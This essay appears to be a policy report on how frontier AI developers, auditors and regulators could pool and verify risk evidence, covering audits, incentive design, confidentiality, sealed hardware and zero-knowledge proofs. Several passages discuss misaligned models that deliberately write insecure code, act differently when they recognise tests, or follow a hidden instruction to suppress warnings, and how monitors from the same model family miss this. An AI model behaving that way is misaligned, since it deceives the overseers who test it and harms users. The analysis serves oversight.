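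Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The obligations in the EU's AI Act apply anyway, so a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and demand access to it, including through its source code, with enforcement from August 2026. On paper this is stronger than the voluntary arrangements, because a company can't withdraw partway through without risking fines. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets, so a developer can't expect to learn from it what a competitor's files contain.

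California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on conclusions. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally. Competitors can read the published summaries, so the law adds to what developers know about one another. But a summary of an assessment is mainly a soft judgment, which a developer can shade as easily as any other.

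SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption would cover nearly every shaded estimate discussed so far. For example, a developer that leaned towards 5% and wrote 3% could defend either number. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and even $1 billion was far too little in the earlier scoring-rule example. A less noticed provision, which requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of any published documents they redact for five years, may help more because a later investigation should be able to recover what was removed.

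The law is stricter about facts, such as whether an incident happened. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state has opened registration. A short deadline does little if the developer hasn't discovered the incident, as with Anthropic's January break-in.

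Illinois has gone further on verification with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin only in 2028. How much they add will depend on whether auditors test the models and read the transcripts, or mainly confirm that each developer followed its own published procedures, which could be weak.

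The White House accord of September 2026 should produce auditors sooner. Anthropic describes the pledge as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. In early December the White House said that the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors may have to examine, are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors about a month before they know those standards.

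The accord is voluntary, and the pledge as Anthropic describes it doesn't specify what the auditors will see. One signatory could give its auditor METR's kind of access, another could hand over only policies and some answers to questions, and both could say they had kept their promise. Accountants can audit a company because they have agreed on what its books should contain. But as Cotra notes, there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on benchmarks. Auditors could still verify many narrower facts, such as how many runs a developer carried out and whether its monitors were switched on.

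The new auditors could also make pooling possible. If the signatories all chose the same assessor, or required their separate auditors to record the same evidence in the same form, they could compare results without showing each other their files. The published pledge doesn't require them to do either. METR (2025) had already said it wanted its work to feed directly into both company risk management and government tracking of risk, but each company would still have to agree.

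| Arrangement | Who receives what | Can the recipient check it? | Can a developer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR pilot, February to March 2026 | METR gets model access, raw reasoning and internal information from four companies; rivals and the public get an industry report | METR can test the models, but takes some answers on trust | Yes, silently, until it approves the use of its information |
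| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | METR gets extensive internal data and interviews; others get a redacted report | METR can check much of it; other readers can check little | Yes, participation is voluntary |
| OpenAI and Anthropic cross-test, 2025 | Each gets the other's public models with some safeguards eased; the public gets the findings | Yes, by testing, but only for those models | Yes, it was a voluntary exercise |
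| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Member firms get vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Usually for vulnerabilities and threats; seldom for another firm's unreleased model | Yes, and members choose what to share |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office gets model reports with random samples from evaluations | Partly, and it can ask for more samples | It can decline to sign, but the AI Act still applies |
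| California's SB 53 | The state gets incident reports and summaries of internal risk; the public gets frameworks and summaries | Incidents can be investigated; the summaries are mostly judgments | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The state gets incident reports; the public gets safety frameworks | Incidents can be investigated | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Independent auditors examine large developers every year | Depends on the records and access that auditors get | No |
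| White House accord, September 2026 | Outside auditors or evaluators, due by the end of December 2026 | Depends on the terms each company agrees | Yes, the accord is voluntary |

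## How much room for misreporting remains after an audit?

In the earlier five-factor example, a developer cut its risk estimate from 0.6% to about 0.14% by lowering every factor by a quarter. Suppose an assessor can establish three of the factors from evidence: whether the model can hide what it is doing, how often monitoring misses a harmful attempt, and how often staff fail to contain the consequences. The developer can still lower the other two, the chance that the model attempts something seriously harmful and the chance that the damage is catastrophic. If it lowers each by a quarter, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.15, or about 0.34%. The developer then understates the risk by a factor of 1.8 instead of 4.2.

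These numbers are illustrative, and the gain depends on which factors the evidence covers. A developer that can no longer understate three factors may understate the other two more. If it halves both, the estimate falls back to 0.15%. If the last factor could defensibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.2, the developer can report anything from 0.06% to 0.6% even when the other four are settled.

Assessors should therefore spend their time on the tests that would narrow the range most. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily focus on what is simplest to assess instead of what matters most for the risk. Even when a factor is testable, settling it takes work. For example, an assessor needs roughly 200 staged attempts to tell a monitoring system that misses 30% of attempts from one that misses 22.5%.

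### What an audit doesn't reach

Some questions, such as whether an accident would grow into a catastrophe, remain untested because nobody can stage the events. Others could be examined, but hardly anyone has tried. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture, which probably affects how well staff would contain an incident. They also found little outside work on whether safeguards were strong enough to counter a clearly defined threat.

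Other dangers lie outside the scope that the developer and assessor agreed. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an accurate finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole:

- Auditors examine the main product, while an internal model with broader permissions poses more risk.
- Auditors examine a system before the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter.
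- Auditors find each component safe, but the components are dangerous in combination.
- Auditors find the public product secure, while thieves could still steal the model from the company's servers.

Tamper-proof records can have the same gap. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe a company that took digital fingerprints of material at 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the material, and 74 of those readings had stopped exactly at the software's size limit. A fingerprint can be genuine even if it covers only part of a file. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what its makers left out and why. Assessors could ask for the same three statements with each batch of transcripts.

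An audit also can't correct a test that misleads both the developer and the assessor. For example, repeating Anthropic's tests of whether models could automate research would have taught an assessor little, because most of the tests had become too easy for the models. Models may also behave differently when they can recognise a test, as Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*.

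Finally, the same evidence can support different risk estimates. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding model is misaligned and would sometimes write insecure code on purpose. If a misaligned model would do so in 1% of tasks, and the model passes 1,000 independent tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But the 1% is an assumption, and if the true rate were 0.1%, a misaligned model would pass all 1,000 tests 37% of the time, so the company's estimate should fall only to 27%. Such a model would still write insecure code about ten times in 10,000 uses. A developer and an assessor can agree about every transcript and still disagree about which rate to assume, so the developer can bias its estimate by choosing the rate that suits it.

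### How dependence affects an assessor's judgment

Assessors can also make mistakes, and they have reasons to err in the developer's favour. Even METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, depends on developers for access. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats.

Nobody has measured how far such pressure shifts assessments of AI, but economists have measured it for credit ratings. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Baghai and Becker (2015), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, used Indian disclosure rules to identify borrowers that also bought other services, such as consulting, from the agencies that rated them. When different agencies rated the same borrower in the same year, those that sold it other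 services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average than those that did not. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+.

Among borrowers with the same rating, those that bought other services were about one percentage point more likely to default within a year, compared with an average default rate of 3.8%. This suggests that their better ratings reflected generosity rather than something the agencies had learned through the extra work. *Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) found that agencies also favoured issuers that brought them more business, especially on very complex deals. Judgments about frontier AI are also complex, which makes favouritism hard to spot.

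*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) reports the most worrying result for a group of AI developers. It studies loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. Rating agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade these borrowers when a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs, especially when the borrowers were among the agencies' most profitable clients. Most reviews of AI risk reports so far have had few direct consequences for the developer. If a bad review could stop a training run or a release, assessors would face much more pressure, so the mild influence on assessors seen so far may be a poor guide to what would happen then.

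Financial auditors have detailed standards, and a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects their work. It still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. In those audits, the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the company's accounts may have been correct. In 2025 the rate ranged from 5% to 34% among the six largest firms (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*).

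The inspectors may face pressure too. The four biggest firms' combined deficiency rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the last drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14 to 17% in 2025. The auditors may have improved, but the government had also replaced most of the regulator's board and cut its budget. Because the inspection process is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the audits got better or the inspectors got more lenient. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors, and it would need to publish enough for outsiders to tell the difference.

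Even a fully independent assessor can run out of time or staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. The six companies that signed the White House accord will look for many of the same people when they hire auditors. More resources could make up for some missing access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that extra data or computing power may make important audits possible even when a company resists giving auditors access to its models.

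### Changing who chooses and pays the assessor

The strongest evidence that better incentives work comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the experiment made four changes:

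- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
- A separate agency repeated a random sample of the measurements without warning. Each had a 20% chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit, often just below it. The changes cut such false reports by 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better people. Gujarat already limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant and could remove those it caught cheating, but those rules had not been enough to prevent the false reports. Because the four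 changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

AI developers could copy most of this. For random assignment to work, they would have to agree in advance on a list of assessors and give each the same access. Otherwise, a developer could still obstruct a strict assessor. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an assessor's tests, but it couldn't check a judgment about the risk of catastrophe the way the Indian agency checked a pollution reading, because no instrument measures the true risk.

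A common fund would stop any one developer from rewarding a lenient assessor. It would help less if all the developers wanted to go ahead and jointly decided whose contract to renew. Long fixed contracts would reduce that problem, and so would putting someone else in charge of the money. Brundage and colleagues suggest regulators or insurers to control it, since an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. But they think insurance suits everyday operational risks better than frontier model development, and they say there is little evidence yet on how well the alternatives work.

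Other industries often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if more than 10 or 15% of its fees come from one client. An assessor that worked only for five AI developers and charged them equally would get 20% of its fees from each. It would need other clients or a different source of funding to meet that standard.

### How much do extra assessors add?

A group could also hire several assessors to work separately. If one is careless or lenient, its results will probably differ from the others'. Extra assessors help much less with mistakes they all tend to make. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

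Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling to estimate how much extra assessors help. If the correlation between any two assessors' misses is ρ, then n assessors are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. They cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, three assessors are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can't raise the figure above 2.3. The AI judges were scoring text, so the correlation between human audit teams might be higher or lower.

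In the earlier example of two companies whose tests each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time, a correlation of 0.44 would raise the chance that both miss it from 9% to 18%.

Assessors who use AI to read transcripts should therefore avoid relying on the developer's own models. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a hidden instruction that makes an AI agent suppress a warning. In their calculation, an outside firm that checks the agent with a model from the same family detects and reports about 9% of such faults. If the firm instead uses another vendor's model and fixed, rule-based checks, it detects and reports 77%. These figures depend on assumptions, including one that 90% of the same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent, so they show only how large the effect could be.

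### Adding up evidence that overlaps

The group can combine results from several sources using likelihood ratios. A result's likelihood ratio is its probability if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. Multiplying the odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the updated odds. The group can do the same with each further result, as long as the results are independent conditional on whether the model is dangerous.

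Suppose five developers assess the same model, and each initially puts the chance that it is dangerous at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A safe model would pass every test. A dangerous one would pass a public test a third of the time and each developer's private test half the time. The model passes them all. Each developer has seen the public result and its own private result, so it puts the odds of danger at 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1 to 24, and all five report a risk of 4%.

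| How the group combines the reports | Resulting chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| It averages the five probabilities | 4% |
| It counts the public test five times, along with the five private tests | 0.003% |
| It counts the public test once and treats the private tests as independent | 0.26% |
| It counts the public test once and allows for overlap between the private tests | 1.7% |

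Counting the public test five times makes the risk look about 80 times smaller than counting it once. The last row assumes that the private tests have similar weaknesses, so a dangerous model that has passed one will pass each of the others 80% of the time. If the private tests always gave the same result, the four extra passes would add no evidence, and the estimated risk would be 4% again.

A shared blind spot limits how much evidence even a huge number of tests can provide. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, 1,000 clean tests reduced the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. If there is a 5% chance that none of these tests can trigger a misaligned model's fault, the odds can't fall below 1 in 20, however many more tests of the same kind the model passes. Evaluators would learn more from a different kind of test than from another thousand of the same kind.

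The group needs more than five reports of 4% to work any of this out. It needs to know which tests each developer ran, which results they shared, and how likely a dangerous model that passes one test is to pass the next.

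## What does sharing cost in confidentiality, and how far can the cost be cut?

A developer that tells its group "we put the risk at 4%" reveals almost nothing about how it trained its model, what the model can do or when it will go on sale. A score of 12 out of 40 is nearly as safe to share, because it is one of only 41 possible values. But if the model used 5 million tokens on each of the 40 challenges, the transcripts behind the score contain 200 million tokens of its reasoning, commands and mistakes. An assessor can use them to recount the successes, but a rival could also use them to study how the model solves problems or to train its own model to imitate it.

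### What each part of the evidence could give away

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what developers and assessors may want to hide from each other. The table applies that list to the evidence a pool would need.

| Evidence | What it could give away | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) | The whole product, which a thief could run without safeguards | Rivals, criminals, hostile states |
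| The model's output probabilities | Parts of its hidden design | Rivals |
| Elicitation records | Ways to get more out of any model | Rivals, attackers |
| Training and computing records | Training methods, data sources, costs, likely release dates | Rivals, people suing the developer |
| Transcripts from unreleased models | Abilities that nobody outside knows about, and raw reasoning | Rivals, investors |
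| Successful runs of dangerous tests | Working attacks or laboratory procedures | Attackers |
| Incident logs and records of real use | Customers' data and security weaknesses | Attackers, people suing the developer |
| Details of safeguards and monitors | Ways around them | Attackers |
| The assessor's own tests | The questions and how it scores the answers | The developer under test |

Training methods are valuable because they save computing power. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival whose methods were eight months behind could therefore halve the computing it needs by learning everything the leader knew. A test file would reveal only part of that knowledge, but a detailed account of how a model was trained could reveal a lot of it.

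A log of real incidents may include whatever a customer typed, so sharing it could reveal secrets that don't belong to the developer. Data protection law can prevent a developer from passing on training data that contains users' content, and it could apply to these logs too.

Assessors need secrecy because a test loses its value once the developer has seen it. The questions can end up in the next model's training data by accident, and the model will then score well without having the general ability. A developer that wanted a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities could train the model to fail those particular questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose software detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the cars' emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because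 it usually knows when a test is taking place.

Secrecy also hinders assessors. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give assessors more access and information, even if the assessors spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew.

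### Competition law and lawsuits

Rivals that exchange plans may also get into trouble with competition law. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, discusses what developers could disclose before training a new model, such as training dates, computing power and expected abilities. A group deciding on a risky step would want much of this information. But competition policy sometimes treats release dates and cost structures as sensitive, and training dates and computing power give clues to both. A company that knows its main rival will launch nothing before June can develop its own product more slowly and keep its prices high.

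Belfield argues that developers can publish such information, or give it to governments, without raising competition concerns. The concern arises when a few competitors share the information privately, and they can reduce that concern by sharing only what is necessary, or by going through a third party or a government process. This advice is about exchanging information, but a pool that also decides whether a member may release a product involves an agreement between competitors. Sending the files through a third party wouldn't settle whether that agreement is allowed.

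Most test evidence doesn't contain a developer's plans. A transcript of a hacking test, for example, doesn't include prices or launch dates. Computing records do show how much a developer spends, but an assessor needs them to spot missing runs, so developers should share them with the assessor but not with rivals.

Developers may also fear that shared records could become evidence against them in court. Belfield mentions the allegation that companies keep quiet about their training data because openness could reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. Bucknall and colleagues say that a developer may stay secretive to protect itself from copyright claims or from complaints about how it handled data.

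A group has less reason to accommodate the fear that shared evidence will be used in court than the fear of losing trade secrets, because the evidence may show that someone was harmed. It still has to take the fear seriously, because if every shared incident report might later appear in a lawsuit, managers may tell their staff to write less down, and the assessor will have less to read. Members could promise not to use one another's files in court, but that wouldn't bind customers, authors or prosecutors. The aviation programme's ban on punitive use helps in part, but it too covers only what members do with the data.

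### How METR protects developers' secrets

An assessor that receives evidence from several developers has to prevent outsiders from stealing it and its own staff from accidentally disclosing it. METR described its precautions in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and puts the level at the start of document and channel names so that staff don't have to remember it. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see the model's outputs. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff call its developer the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is.

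METR also warns its staff about less obvious leaks. A calendar entry can appear on a screen outside a meeting room. Confirming that METR doesn't have access to a certain model makes it easier to guess which ones it does have. A bet on a public prediction market can reveal what the bettor knows. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

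Some of these rules would hinder a pool. For example, METR's staff are supposed to avoid saying, except in official communication, that no company is close to being able to do some task. This protects the companies, but a pool's agreement with its assessor would have to allow such comparisons.

In August, METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents. The first began in March, when a researcher without access to sensitive material ran AI agents on a personal cloud computer. The researcher had used AI to build an app for this, and a flaw in the app silently turned off its login check. An attacker found the system, asked one of the agents for its access key, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run publicly available models, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR had received the credits for free, so it got no bill that would have revealed the theft,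 and its staff were used to the errors that heavy use produces.

In May, hackers began probing METR's public systems, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could have let someone read unpublished results. METR had mistakenly put some sensitive material in the database behind the viewer. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

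| Kind of data | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results already online | Nothing to steal |
| General model access | Unpublished results on public models, and keys to those models | Attackers stole and used one key; the bug made unpublished results reachable |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs of private models, hidden reasoning, keys to private models | The bug made some outputs reachable, but METR believes the attackers didn't access them |
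| Highly sensitive information | Designs, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | METR reports no exposure |

This is METR's own account, although its security consultant checked the findings on the first incident. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive data in either case. Keeping different kinds of data apart worked in March, because the researcher's computer had no sensitive keys on it, but partly failed in May, because some data was in the wrong place. METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, hired a head of security and added spending alerts where it could.

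A pool would make its assessor a more attractive target. Suppose each assessor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. If five developers each use a different assessor, there is a 23% chance of at least one breach, and each breach exposes one company. If they share an assessor, the chance falls to 5%, but a breach could expose all five. The average number of companies exposed is the same. A shared assessor could afford better security than five small ones, but would also attract more capable attackers.

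### Limiting who sees what

Even so, a common intermediary reduces the number of copies. If five developers send their files to one another, each holds four rivals' files, which makes 20 sets. With an intermediary, there are only five, all held by an organisation that doesn't build models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral body that can see the whole evaluation and tell each side what it needs to know. They expect companies to resist giving up control, and the body has to be trustworthy. METR played much of this role for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026.

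The intermediary can then pass on different amounts to different people. Belfield gives an example from computer security: a company could tell the public whether it considers its protection good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government which measures it has taken. A pool could sort its evidence in a similar way:

- **The public** gets the conclusions, the scores, the number of runs and the assessor's opinion.
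- **Other developers** also get the results for each task and enough about the elicitation to judge how hard the developer tried.
- **The assessor** also gets the transcripts, the computing records and the incident logs.
- **Nobody outside** gets a copy of the weights.

Some information becomes less sensitive over time. A release date is no longer secret once the model is out, and an attack does less damage after the developer has fixed the weakness, so the pool could give more people access to such material after a fixed delay. Other useful information reveals very little even when shared immediately. For example, Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier, which would let outsiders see whether two tests used the same version without learning anything about its design.

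Redaction removes only parts of a document. It works best when a reviewer who has read the original says whether the missing parts matter. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, as they did with Anthropic's heavy redactions in November 2026. A developer can often replace a secret figure with a range, but the reviewer then has to check that the range isn't misleading, as "less than 2" can be for an estimate of 1.97.

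An assessor can also work on the developer's premises, so the files never leave the building. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI over six days without payment, and that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. An investigator on site has a better chance of comparing suspicious transcripts with other records.

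On-site work protects the developer much better than it protects the assessor. The developer can record any questions run on its computers, whether the assessor works on site or sends them over the internet. Some companies promise certain customers not to keep any data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their most secret set away from the company's servers.

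### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that runs a program privately and can prove which program ran. The manufacturer builds secret keys into each chip. The chip encrypts everything the program holds in memory, so the computer's owner can't read it. It also takes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a key only a genuine chip could have.

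Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, show how a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other could use such a chip:

1. The auditor agrees with a regulator on the test questions and on the program that will run and score them.
2. The chip starts the sealed software, creates a new encryption key and signs a report on what it is running.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the report. If it matches the software they expected, the developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the sealed software can unlock them.
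4. The software takes fingerprints of the model and the test. It then runs the test in a separate compartment, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest.
5. The software releases one overall result. The chip signs a statement that links the result to the fingerprints, and the statement goes into a public log.
6. When customers use the model later, the developer can run it in another sealed environment, which refuses to load a model with a different fingerprint.

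The auditor tests the model without seeing it or showing the developer the questions. The sixth step also gives users evidence that they are talking to the model that was tested, as long as the developer serves them from sealed hardware.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that they compressed to save memory. It ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The sealed environment had no access to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models, so the prototype produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on a GPU. Running without a GPU raised the cost about 22 times, and sealing the program then roughly doubled it.

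At those rates, the 40-challenge hacking test would cost $11,600 instead of $240, which is still cheap for a frontier developer, but a single run of 5 million tokens would take a month instead of seven hours. The compressed model also got only 51.4% of the general knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed version on a GPU. In a test of dangerous abilities, a lower score like this favours the developer by making the full model look safer than it is. An audit of a compressed model should therefore be treated as a minimum estimate of the full model's abilities, like a test with weak elicitation.

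Newer GPUs have their own sealed mode, which removes most of the slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed in this mode on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With badly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they didn't test whether the protection could withstand an attack. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also reports small losses, less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

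In November 2026, Google and the research institute AVERI used the method to protect real secrets from each other, which they believe was a first. A 2024 pilot by the UK's AI institute and Anthropic had tested only GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google loaded a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into a sealed Nvidia GPU, and AVERI tested it with private questions on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed these questions before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate private test.

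Both sides in such a test may also want to hide their code, which makes it harder to check that the code won't leak secrets. Trask and colleagues address this by restricting hidden code to a list of approved operations that can't send anything outside. But in the pilot, Google's model depended on proprietary software that the team couldn't rewrite in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that no outsider had inspected. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service and operated the service that verified the chip's report. A sealed chip is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chipmaker work together against them, but that protection is weaker when the cloud company is itself one of the users.

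Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. The pilot used a small model on a single GPU, but Trask and colleagues say frontier models will need many connected machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise finds a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, though it notes that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to close it.

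Sealed hardware still requires everyone to trust the chipmaker. Researchers have broken some earlier designs, for example by giving the chip false information about where data sits in its memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the result more credible but the secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the model. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the protection also doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

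A developer can also use sealed hardware only for spot checks. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the developer trains and runs its model normally while recording fingerprints of intermediate results. The client later picks small blocks of the work at random, and a sealed chip repeats them and compares the results. If the developer had tampered with 5% of the blocks, 60 random checks would catch it about 95% of the time. This could help an assessor confirm that a model was trained as the developer described, without seeing its weights.

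### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. For an AI test, the developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. Nobody can read the weights from the commitment, and the developer can't change them afterwards. The developer then runs the test and produces a proof that the committed model gave those answers. The method turns the model's arithmetic into a huge set of equations and checks random combinations of them, so even one false step would almost certainly show up. Unlike sealed hardware, it doesn't require trusting a chipmaker.

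*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how to combine zero-knowledge proofs into certificates showing that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated score on public questions. Because the questions are public, the certificate protects only the developer's secrets. An assessor with a secret test would still need sealed hardware or an intermediary.

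Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. The table shows how much faster they have become, using figures from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). The figures are for different tasks on different hardware, so they give only rough orders of magnitude.

| Method | Model | Speed or cost of proving | Hides the weights? |
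|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one short input | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, by Anthropic | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU | Yes |
| Random paths, by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2, 7 billion | 5.8 milliseconds to record the calculation | No |

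Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. If a developer could divide the 200 million tokens of the hacking test into pieces of 4,096, it would need about 49,000 proofs, which would take 52 days on one GPU and cost roughly $3,100. Frontier models are much larger, and long transcripts are harder to prove than short pieces, so the real test would take longer and cost more, but the developer could still afford it. The bigger problem is that each proof leaks a little information. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model, and this test would require more than twice that many. For now, Sable therefore suits open models, whose weights are already public.

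Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof confirms only one token, the model's most likely next token. That is enough to check a multiple-choice answer but not a long hacking attempt. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Song puts the proving time at about 71 to 93 times what a normal system takes to read the same text.

Both systems also prove something about a slightly different model from the one customers use. Rounding in ordinary AI calculations varies slightly between computers, so the proof needs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the original about the most likely next token (a word or word fragment) 86.3% of the time. Two other models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics.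 Such differences would hardly affect a short quiz, but in a long hacking attempt, one different token early on can change the steps the model takes later. The developer would therefore have to run the whole test on the whole-number version.

Anchuri and colleagues' method requires much less computation because it checks only small samples of the calculation. The developer records the activity of every artificial neuron while the model answers and commits to that record. The checker picks a neuron in the final layer at random and verifies that its value follows from the committed weights and the neurons that feed into it. The checker then picks one of those neurons and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the original question. A developer that secretly used a very different model would have trouble producing a record that passes these checks.

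This took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds for the same model on the same computer, more than 60,000 times as long. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it gives a weaker guarantee. The method should detect when a developer has used a substantially different model, but Anchuri and colleagues haven't shown that it catches every kind of cheating. They tried to forge convincing records for Llama-2 and failed every time, though a better attack may exist. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights and activity, so a developer with a closed model would probably allow it only with an assessor it already trusts.

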